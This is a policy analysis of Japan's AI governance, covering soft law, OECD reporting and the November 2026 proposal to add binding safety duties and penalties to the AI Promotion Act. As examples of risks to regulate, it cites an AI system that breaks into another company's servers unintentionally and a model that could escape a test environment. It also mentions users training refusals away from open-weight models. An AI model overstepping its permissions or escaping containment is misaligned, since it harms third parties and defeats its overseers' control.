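None of METI's seven hypothetical cases concerns a weapon, but the same reasoning would apply to an attacker who used a chatbot to make one. The developer could argue that hardly any users attempt this. The victims could answer that the harm is incomparably worse than a stolen likeness. METI asked little of the image developer partly because infringing a celebrity's publicity right isn't a crime, and that reason disappears in the case of a biological attack. A court might therefore expect the developer to have tested for the capability before release. This is the best argument that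 Japanese law already encourages such tests, but it has several weaknesses:

- Victims can claim damages only after an attack. The damages could also exceed everything the developer owns, and beyond that point the threat of a larger award changes nothing.
- The victims have to prove their case, although the developer holds much of the evidence. Courts have sometimes presumed negligence, for instance when a doctor ignored the instructions supplied with a drug, but METI treats this as exceptional.
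- Product liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, covers movable goods and not software by itself. A robot controlled by faulty AI can be a defective product, but a chatbot can't.
- METI's expert group did not discuss open-source AI, or cases where the developer, the provider and the business user are three separate companies. A foreign model often reaches Japanese users through just such a chain.

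Testing can also create evidence against a developer. If a company finds that its model gives useful help with a pathogen and releases it unchanged, the test report is evidence that the company could foresee the harm. A company that never tested can say it didn't know, though a court may decide that a reasonable developer would have checked. Liability therefore rewards companies that test and act on the results, but it may discourage testing by a company that intends to release the model whatever it finds.

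Civil law can reach foreign developers, at least in principle. A Japanese court can hear a claim against an overseas company that does business in Japan, and offering a service in Japanese is important evidence that it does. The court can usually also hear a claim if the harm occurred in Japan, and Japanese law would then normally apply. But if the developer keeps its assets abroad, the victims might have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

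### Do developers keep voluntary promises?

The United States provides a useful test, because leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 on the safety and security of their models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's actions against a rubric, using public information. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%.

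This offers some support for soft law, because the Forum's members include the developers whose models matter most for dangerous capabilities. But these companies had chosen to join a safety body, so they may already have been more willing than others to work on safety. An overall score also combines many subjects, so a company could earn 83% and still have a poor test for biological weapons. A low score might reflect secrecy rather than inaction.

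The commitments were designed without a way to monitor whether companies carried them out or to inform the public. Many were also so vague that it was unclear what would satisfy them. Japan's domestic guidelines have both problems, which is why Naoto Ikegai wanted the government to collect progress reports from the providers of influential models.

The most sensitive information may circulate among companies without reaching a government. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, share information about vulnerabilities, attacks on their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how the companies have used the agreement. It could make the industry safer, but it doesn't give Japanese officials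 any of this information.

### What have companies reported to the OECD?

The Hiroshima code is better than the White House commitments in this respect because it has a reporting scheme. The OECD launched the scheme in February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections, one of which covers how organisations identify and evaluate risks. The OECD publishes the answers, so the Japanese government can read them without requesting them.

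The first batch contained 19 reports. Bogen and colleagues studied the 24 that organisations had filed by late November 2025. Japanese organisations wrote nine and American organisations seven. Canada and Germany contributed two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The organisations included developers of large models, cloud companies, telecommunications operators and consultancies.

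Japan's lead in filings is the clearest sign that its soft law changes what companies do. Filing is voluntary and takes work, and Japan, which started the process, encourages its companies to take part. Several organisations found that filing also helped them clarify who was responsible for what internally. Others filed to show support for international norms, prepare for regulation or reassure clients.

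The reports contain much less about dangerous capabilities. The OECD found that organisations developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Japan AISI doesn't ask for this important practice in its guides. But a threshold protects people only if the company measures the capability well, and the reports contain little evidence of that. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations described their red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates or benchmark results. Most also failed to distinguish their current practices from planned ones.

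The reports also varied by type of company. Telecommunications operators and IT service firms wrote methodically about committees, legal reviews and security procedures, but engaged little with the risks of frontier models, which is understandable because they mostly don't build them. Developers of large models tended to link to their own published policies and technical documents, and some of their answers were vague about how those policies worked in practice.

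The vagueness is partly due to the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how. For example, a developer could truthfully say that it tests for misuse after spending one afternoon on it.

In May 2026 the OECD released a shorter second version of the questionnaire to make participation easier, especially for small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026). *Unmitigated?* (2026) considers the new version an improvement but points out that it doesn't ask organisations which AI risks they face, or which safeguard addresses which risk. A developer whose model is good at designing pathogens could therefore file a complete report without mentioning biology.

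The questionnaire is probably not the only cause of this problem, because large companies also seldom link safeguards to specific risks when they write freely. *Unmitigated?* looked at what the world's 100 largest companies had published about their AI safeguards, and found that 71 reported at least one but rarely said which risk it addressed.

### Could officials judge an assessment from these reports?

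Officials could sometimes notice that an assessment was clearly missing, but they would struggle to tell a good one from a bad one. To judge a test for biological risks, an official would need to know which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how long they spent testing, what they found, and what result would have stopped the release. The OECD reports rarely contain such detail, and in spring 2026 Japan AISI had too few specialists to make up for this by running its own tests.

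Developers' longer technical documents are more useful. The Liberal Democratic Party wants the government to continuously collect and analyse these documents, including system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the tests its developer ran. This would be cheap and wouldn't depend on anyone's cooperation, but each developer would still choose what to publish.

More precise questions would help even without penalties. *Unmitigated?* recommends that companies report against a fixed list of controls and state which risk each control addresses, so that readers can compare companies and follow changes over time. The US government's voluntary risk framework lists 72 kinds of practice that could serve as a starting point. However, a single fixed list would suit neither a frontier developer nor a three-person consultancy well, so the OECD would probably need separate questions for each.

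Japan has already drafted something similar for intellectual property. White & Case reports that under a draft code the Cabinet Office released in December 2025, generative AI companies would announce on their websites whether they accept its principles, then describe how they follow each one or explain why they don't. The draft carries no fines, but it would let officials and customers see which companies had refused to answer. It would also specify what an answer must contain, such as an overview of the training data.

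The same "comply or explain" method could work for dangerous capabilities. A developer would state whether it had tested a model before release, with safeguards removed, for its ability to help with biological weapons, and give a reason if it had not. Companies could keep hazardous details secret. Officials still couldn't be sure the test was any good, but they would be more likely to notice if a developer left the subject out.

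### Would the assessments exist without Japan?

Even if every leading developer tested its newest model thoroughly before offering it in Japan, that wouldn't prove that Japan's soft law works, because the developers may have run the tests to comply with laws elsewhere. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models already apply, and California's frontier AI law, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A company that sells the same model everywhere doesn't need to repeat its tests for Japan.

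The OECD reports give this explanation some support. The OECD found that the organisations' approaches to classifying risk broadly followed frameworks such as the EU AI Act. Some organisations also saw their report as preparation for regulation, which suggests that they expected binding rules somewhere.

But developers began these tests before foreign law required them to. Anthropic published its first policy on dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar framework that December. Japan issued its business guidelines in April 2024, and the EU AI Act came into force that August. The leading developers therefore started on their own initiative, amid political pressure mostly from outside Japan, although the newer laws add penalties for stopping.

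Better evidence that Japan's approach influences developers would be a developer that tested its safeguards in Japanese at Japan AISI's request, or a Japanese company with no business in Europe or California that measured a dangerous capability because of the guidelines. The closest existing evidence is the nine Japanese reports to the OECD. They show that Japan can persuade companies to describe their practices, which is easier than persuading them to run an expensive test that might delay a product.

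If foreign law is the main reason developers assess serious risks, Japan still benefits, because a model made safer for other markets is also safer in Japan. But European and Californian officials receive information that Japan has no right to see. Their rules may not cover a developer that sells only in Japan, and tests in English may miss attacks in Japanese. Japan also has no vote on those rules or on changes to them. METI notes that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of its requirements for high-risk AI systems until as late as August 2028. That proposal didn't concern tests of general-purpose models, but a later one might.

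### The dispute over flexible regulation

Japanese defenders of the present system start from a different problem. Yokoyama argues that AI governance is urgent in Japan because of "the economic and social cost of AI going unused". The country is short of workers in nursing, farming, construction and other fields, and the engineers who maintain its ageing computer systems are close to retirement. On this view, a rule that drives companies away from AI also does harm, even though no single accident reveals it.

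The Act's defenders can also point to increased use of AI, which is relevant to the Act's main purpose but doesn't show that anyone assessed a risk. After parliament passed the Act, personal use of generative AI rose sharply and trial use within companies approached international levels, according to KeAi Publishing. The gap between large and small companies in deploying AI did not narrow, which Wang attributes to small firms' lack of money, technical staff and managerial authority. More use of AI could make careful assessment more important.

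Flexibility also has advantages for safety, because companies can adjust their checks under the business guidelines faster than parliament can legislate. A company that fears no penalty may be more open about a failed test, which is also the argument for keeping Japan AISI out of enforcement.

The main criticism comes from Wang and Yokoyama themselves, who warn that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, high-impact events. In their account, guidelines work in Japan because officials and companies learn from each other through repeated dealings, complaints and small failures. Rare events may provide too little of this feedback. A company that leaks customer data gets angry calls the next day and improves, but one that skips a biological test may hear nothing for years and conclude that the test was unnecessary.

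They also warn that writing AI promotion into a statute may make the government slower to regulate when it needs to. Ministries organise their staff and budgets around the purpose a law gives them, and companies plan on the assumption that that purpose will continue.

The Liberal Democratic Party, which has championed the soft-law approach, now shares part of this criticism. Its May 2026 paper still calls for active use of soft law and rejects a simple choice between strong and weak regulation, but it argues that lawmakers can no longer wait for a serious accident before they start drafting. It asks the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for malicious businesses that ignore requests under Article 16, and calls for continued study of whether companies whose AI is especially important to society should report on their safety arrangements. The party's main worry is that in an emergency Japan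 would know less than Europe, the United States or China, whose governments have broader powers to demand answers.

The defenders' best reply is that Japan can change its approach without amending the Act. The government has to revise the AI Basic Plan every year, and Wang and Yokoyama note that this cycle continued through a change of prime minister. The July 2026 revision tasked the government with evaluating frontier models. An annual revision can redirect officials and budgets quickly, but it can't require a developer to give those officials a model to test.

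## What would the amendments outlined in November 2026 change?

The amendments would create Japan's first binding safety duties for companies that provide highly capable AI. These companies would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's questions. A company that refused to answer or disobeyed an order could face a penalty. The amendments were still only a proposal when the government outlined a draft bill on 27 November 2026. The published accounts of the proposal do not mention a duty to test models or specify how capable a model must be before the rules apply.

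### From the review to a draft bill

The government had dropped the idea of special duties for the riskiest models by February 2025, but returned to it in autumn 2026. On 22 October, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, to press ahead with reviewing AI-related law, including the Act, and with strengthening Japan AISI. Most of Kihara's other instructions were about spreading the use of AI.

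日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) reports that officials explained how a new working group would review the Act at a meeting of the government's expert panel on 26 October. They also sketched what public services, industry and daily life with AI could look like in 2030, and noted that some sectors made little use of generative AI, with a rate of 8.9% in healthcare and social care.

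George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member working group. Naoto Ikegai, Atsushi Okada and Miho Naganuma had already debated Article 16 on the expert panel that spring. The other members are Naoaki Okazaki, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo; Keiji Tonomura, a lawyer; and Yosuke Okada, the chief executive of ABEJA, which argued in 2024 that the law should not regulate the underlying technology.

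The proposal took shape in a month:

- On 28 October the members discussed the limits of the current law. Some also warned against treating every problem that involves AI as a matter for AI law.
- On 11 November the Cabinet Office presented four elements of a possible law: a duty to take safety measures, reports to the government, a power to make recommendations, and a power to give orders backed by penalties. Six companies gave evidence the same day.
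- On 18 November the Cabinet Office circulated a draft outline in writing. It split the reports into two kinds and added a larger role for Japan AISI.
- On 27 November the government outlined a draft bill. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that it wants to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet.

### Which AI and which risks

The Cabinet Office started by dividing AI into systems above a certain level of capability and all others, and risks into a few specified ones and all others. As 日本時事新聞 describes the slides, officials saw a strong need for hard law only for the specified risks of highly capable AI. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else.

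The specified risks are cyberattacks, terrorism with CBRNE weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that gravely disrupts society. Unlike the first two, the third can arise without anyone misusing a model. Kyodo News, as relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home, gives the example of an AI system that breaks into another company's servers without anyone intending it.

Japan's Cabinet Office said in the outline of 18 November that it was "not appropriate" to regulate the development or use of AI as such, or to cover all of AI's risks in one general law. It also saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI. The proposal is therefore much narrower than the EU AI Act, which also regulates AI in fields such as hiring and education.

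The amendments would not help much with the disputes that first exposed the Act's weakness, because the specified risks do not include copied anime characters or sexualised pictures of real people. If the Cabinet Office wrote to X about Grok again, it would probably still have to rely on voluntary cooperation under Article 16, even if X's owner had to answer questions about cyberattacks.

The duties would fall on companies that provide AI as a service. Officials said they concentrated on these providers because industry laws don't impose suitable duties on them, while criminal law and industry laws already deal with much of what users do. The outline singles out providers whose AI could play a "core role" in causing serious harm, and suggests excluding services that pose little risk by design, such as those built for one narrow purpose.

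A second condition is that the service is used in Japan. The outline gives two reasons for this: a Japanese statute should cover only services that could cause serious harm in Japan, and a company needs to be able to tell whether the law applies to it. If people in Japan use a foreign service "to a certain extent", the law should cover it as a matter of course.

A company that only builds another company's model into its product, like the software firm with the pharmacy tool, would have lighter duties or none. The outline states that it is reasonable for the model's provider to take the safety measures, and that caution is needed about giving the software firm the same duties if the law already secures the model's safety. For dangerous capabilities, this arrangement works better than the division of labour in the AI Guidelines for Business.

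### What would change for a provider

The table compares the Act in force with the proposal, for a provider that meets both conditions.

| | Act in force | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | No duty | Duty to take them against the specified risks |
| Serious harm | No duty to report | Duty to report it |
| Questions from the government | "Must cooperate", with no penalty | Duty to answer, with a penalty for refusing |
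| What officials can do about weak safeguards | Guidance and advice | A recommendation, then an order backed by a penalty |
| Japan AISI | No powers | A larger role, still undefined |

When serious harm occurs, the provider would have to report it to the government without being asked. The government could also demand information, which the outline describes as indispensable when serious harm has occurred *or might occur*. Covering harm that might occur matters most for dangerous capabilities. It would address the complaint members raised in October that the analysis of cases under Article 16 has to wait until somebody's rights have been infringed.

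The outline does not define serious harm. A cyberattack that closes a hospital for a week would presumably count. It is less clear whether a provider would have to report that it closed the account of a user who had almost finished planning a biological attack. Nobody would have been hurt, but officials would learn more from that report than from many minor accidents.

The outline is vaguest about its plan for Japan AISI. It describes the institute as already evaluating the safety of AI models, among other work, but the Cabinet Office wrote in April that the institute lacked the people and money to evaluate models itself. The description may refer to the institute's joint exercises with other countries. A larger role could mean writing the technical criteria for safety measures, testing models, or advising officials on whether to issue an order. Each of these needs specialists, and advising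 on orders would bring the institute close to enforcement.

### Indirect penalties

The outline rejects direct penalties for what a company does, or fails to do, in developing or using AI. It favors "indirect" penalties, which apply when a company later refuses to cooperate with the authorities.

Suppose a provider releases a model with weak safeguards, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The weak safeguards alone would not be an offence under the amended Act. The provider would have to report the harm, and could face a penalty if it did not. According to Kyodo, if officials found the safeguards inadequate, they would first recommend improvements, then order them if the provider ignored the recommendation, and penalise the provider if it disobeyed the order. The hospital could still sue for negligence under existing law.

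A provider that refused to answer a formal request for information could apparently be penalized without first receiving an order, because the outline lists penalties for breaching the reporting duties as well as for disobeying orders. One passage also refers to penalties for ignoring a recommendation, which conflicts with the outline's own list and with Kyodo's account. The conflict will have to be resolved in the bill.

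This design eases the study group's worry that a statute with penalties must spell out exactly what it forbids. With indirect penalties, the statute can stay general because the order supplies the specifics. Officials might order a company to block a particular kind of request by a certain date, and the company would know what it had to do. Researchers also wouldn't have to fear prosecution for an honest mistake.

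The drawback is that a company can wait until officials object before addressing safety. A company that neglects safety risks nothing under the Act unless officials examine its model, and even then it gets at least one warning before any penalty. This works for a slow problem, such as a weak filter that lets through a few more dangerous answers each month, but it works poorly for a sudden one, because someone can use a model to help plan an attack while officials and lawyers are still discussing the recommendation.

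Members of the working group had raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties in cases that affect public safety. The outline rules out direct penalties, but emergency orders would still fit its approach because a company would be penalized only if it disobeyed one. The drafters could copy Japan's data protection law, which already lets the regulator issue an order without first making a recommendation when the matter is urgent.

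### How large are the penalties?

The outline of 18 November did not specify a type of penalty or a maximum. The draft bill of 27 November set penalties of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for a business that disobeys an order and up to a year in prison for individuals, according to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan. Faisal also reports that officials could make on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safety measures.

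These details are not well confirmed. Jiji's English report and Kyodo's account, as relayed by IT Home, both mention penalties but give no amounts. The details are plausible, though, because the maximums match those for disobeying an order under Japan's data protection law, a likely template for the drafters, and because inspection powers are common in Japanese statutes that let officials demand reports. The figures could still change before the bill reaches the Diet.

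A fine of 100 million yen would be small by international standards. According to the comparison the Cabinet Office gave the working group, US state laws such as California's allow civil penalties of up to $1 million, and the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, nearly 480 times the reported Japanese maximum.

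A large developer could easily pay the Japanese fine rather than disclose a test result if disclosure would cost it more. But a possible prison sentence would also deter its managers, at least if they lived in Japan or wanted to travel there. Banks and ministries would also hesitate to buy from a supplier that had broken an official order, which is a much clearer reason for a customer to leave than a failure to follow a guideline.

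### What the companies asked for

The Cabinet Office published papers from some of the companies that gave evidence on 11 November. Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions (SoftBank's developer of Japanese language models) disagreed most about whether the law should impose duties before a company offers a model to the public.

Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models, who would be legally required to report serious incidents and to publish or submit a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy the authorities in several countries, and proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards the legal duty.

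This is notable evidence against relying on soft law, because it comes from a company that the law would bind. But Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It already has to meet Californian and European rules, so a similar Japanese rule would cost it little, particularly if one report served for all of them. A binding rule would also apply to competitors that spend less on safety. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but Anthropic's support doesn't show that the duties would be easy for every company to meet.

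Google thought it wise to avoid a "rigid approach" and asked the government not to introduce duties that apply before a company provides its AI. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to cover mainly cases that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, whatever its size or country of origin and whether or not it published its model's weights.

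Google's concern about delay is understandable, since slow approval could leave Japanese users with older models. But its position has a serious drawback for dangerous capabilities, because a criminal may use a public model before anyone files a report, and reports limited to actual damage would omit near misses.

SB Intuitions argued that if the rules did not reach services run from abroad, the burden would fall mainly on companies that take precautions in Japan. It wanted the system to work the same way wherever a provider is located. It also asked the government to request only what it needs and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets.

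The outline accommodates much of this. It covers foreign services, promises care with trade secrets, and aims to fit foreign rules and avoid duplicate paperwork. But the published summary does not call for regular risk reports, which Anthropic had proposed. This seems a missed opportunity, because a report every six months would tell officials about a capability before anything went wrong, whereas officials requesting information must already know what to ask.

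### The withheld test results under the proposed rules

Consider again the foreign developer that refuses to give the Cabinet Office its biological test results, in a case where nobody is known to have misused the model. Under the Act in force it can refuse without any legal penalty. Under the proposal, events might go like this:

1. Officials first check that the law covers the developer. A general-purpose model that is very good at biology should meet the capability condition, wherever the line falls. They also need to show that enough people in Japan use it.

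2. The developer has no duty to volunteer anything, because no serious harm has occurred. Officials therefore have to request the results.

3. They need a legal ground for the request. If the bill lets them ask for whatever they need to check a provider's safety measures, they can ask about any covered model. If it lets them ask only when harm has occurred or might occur, the developer could demand to know why they suspect its model, and the best evidence might be in the results they are asking for. The outline's wording allows either version.

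4. The developer refuses. It now risks a penalty. Its argument about trade secrets is weaker than before, since the outline promises to handle such information carefully but doesn't suggest that companies may withhold it. Officials would do well to offer a secure way of reading the results, because details of a biological test are also dangerous in the wrong hands.

5. Suppose instead that the developer replies that it never tested the model for biological risks. If that is true, it has answered the question and broken no reporting duty. Officials could respond by recommending a test and, if the developer ignored them, ordering one. This works only if the law treats testing as a safety measure.

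6. If the developer hands over results that show a serious danger, officials can recommend stronger safeguards and later order them. The published accounts don't explain whether an order could go as far as stopping the service.

The fourth step is a real improvement, because the developer would have a legal reason to share what it knows. The fifth shows the main gap. Unless the law also requires tests, it could reward developers that avoid testing, because they would have no alarming results that they have to disclose.

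### Would "safety measures" include a duty to test?

The outline requires "measures to secure safety" from the risks of AI but does not list the measures. Kyodo's account of the bill gives two examples. Companies would have to make their AI refuse questions on subjects such as how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent it from overstepping its limits, as it did in the unintended break-in. Jiji mentions only measures to prevent cyberattacks. Both accounts describe what a safeguard should achieve, and neither mentions evaluation.

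A duty to make a model refuse dangerous questions implies some testing. A company can't know that the refusals work unless it tries to get past them, and an official could fairly call an untested filter an inadequate measure. The duty to prevent break-ins also implies testing, since a developer would have to watch an AI agent at work in a closed environment to see whether it stays within its permissions. A careful company would therefore probably read the duty as requiring red teaming.

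The duty is much less likely to be read as requiring a test of what the model could do without its safeguards. Japan AISI's two voluntary guides don't include such a test either, so if the government used them as the standard for "safety measures", binding law would have the same gap.

It is also uncertain when the duty would begin to apply. On 11 November the Cabinet Office left open how the law should treat research, development and the provision of a service. The outline a week later covered service providers, which probably excludes a model used only by the developer's own staff. Such a model could still break out of a test environment and damage another company's systems. For a model planned for release, the duty might apply only from the release day, though the company would have to prepare its safeguards earlier to comply by then.

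The drafters could remove most of this doubt with one sentence defining safety measures to include assessing, before release and after major changes, whether the model has a capability that could lead to one of the specified harms. Japan AISI or a ministry could set out the methods in guidance and update them as the technology changes. This requirement would conflict with Google's request, and some members might see it as regulating development itself. The duty would still be narrow, since only a few companies build such models and many of them already run similar tests.

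### Where to draw the capability line

The law can't work until companies know which models it covers. One member of the working group warned in October that companies would hold back if they couldn't judge for themselves which models were covered.

The simplest method is to measure the computing power used to train a model, counted as the total number of arithmetic operations. The Cabinet Office compared two examples. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ operations, while state laws such as California's treat a model as a frontier model from 10²⁶. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, and officials can check it without help from biologists or cybersecurity experts.

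A fixed computation threshold can quickly go out of date because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. Members pointed out that the amount needed would fall, and suggested measuring capabilities as well. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, and it would drop below the European threshold soon afterwards. The real rate may be faster or slower, and it differs between abilities.

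A threshold based on capability fits the danger better. For example, the law could cover any model that can find and exploit flaws in a well-defended network without human help. But somebody has to measure that ability, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. A developer that wanted to stay outside the law would have a reason to test badly or not at all. If the law instead required companies to show that a model falls below the threshold, they would in effect have to run capability tests, even if the bill didn't explicitly require them.

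A combination would probably work best. The law could presume that it covers models above a certain amount of computation, let developers rebut this with good test results, and let the government add smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. The working group had not chosen among these options by 18 November, and Kyodo reported after the bill was outlined that the detailed criteria were still undecided.

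The condition about use in Japan raises a different problem because a biological attack needs only one user. That person may also be outside Japan, using a service that hardly anyone in Japan has heard of. Counting users does make sense for harm that grows with the size of a service, and it spares a small foreign company from studying Japanese law because of a dozen customers there. A lower user threshold for the most dangerous capabilities would cover more of the services that could enable such an attack, but officials would then have to deal with more foreign companies.

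### Open-weight models

Members also asked how the law could deal with open-weight models whose developers are unknown. Even when the developer is known, a duty to make a model refuse dangerous questions achieves little if users can train the refusals away on their own computers. An order to fix a released model also can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

A check before release matters more for open-weight models than for any others, because it is the developer's last chance to keep the weights private. The outline contains little about these models. Its focus on services would naturally cover a company that hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it. The lighter treatment of companies that build on other firms' models should not apply to that host, because that treatment depends on the law having already secured the safety of the underlying model. Someone who runs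 the model privately would be a user, and the penalties in the amendments are not aimed at users.

Google's request for equal treatment of open-weight models is partly persuasive. If the law exempted these models, a developer could avoid its duties by publishing the weights, which would make the danger harder to control. But a small Japanese laboratory should not need lawyers to share a modest model for research. A sensible capability threshold would exempt the laboratory and still cover the most dangerous open-weight releases.

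### Enforcing the law abroad

The most important providers are foreign. Jiji believes the drafters had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and Faisal adds Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Kyodo News, relayed by IT Home, noted on 11 November that if the rules cover American developers, the government will have to work out how to protect users in Japan effectively.

Naming foreign companies in the statute would settle whether the Act covers them, which the present text leaves to interpretation. It would not give Japanese officials the power to inspect an office in California or collect a fine there. An American company with a Tokyo subsidiary and many Japanese customers would probably still comply, but a company with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore an order, much as it can ignore a request today.

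Japan has already faced this problem in telecommunications. Since 2021, the Telecommunications Business Act has required foreign operators to appoint a representative or agent in Japan, and it lets the communications minister publish the names of operators that break the law. Similar provisions in the AI Promotion Act would give officials someone to send an order to and make clear that they may name a company that refuses to comply. The published accounts of the AI proposal mention neither provision.

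If a foreign provider defied an order, ministries could also stop buying its services, and Japan could ask the company's home government for help. Such requests would be easier if that country imposed similar duties, which is one practical reason the outline emphasizes consistency with foreign rules.

### When could the rules take effect?

On 9 November, Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference hosted by the French government that Japan would review the Act and related rules. Kyodo reported two days later that the government intended to publish an overall reform plan by the end of the year. In October, Kihara had set a slightly slower pace, giving instructions for work on strengthening AI governance to become concrete soon after New Year.

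The government has not announced a date for submitting the bill. The next ordinary session of the Diet, which normally opens in January, is the earliest realistic opportunity for a full debate. The original Act took full effect about three months after the Diet passed it, but it imposed no penalties. The amended version would need a capability threshold, reporting procedures and officials who can judge safety measures, so companies would probably get more time to prepare.
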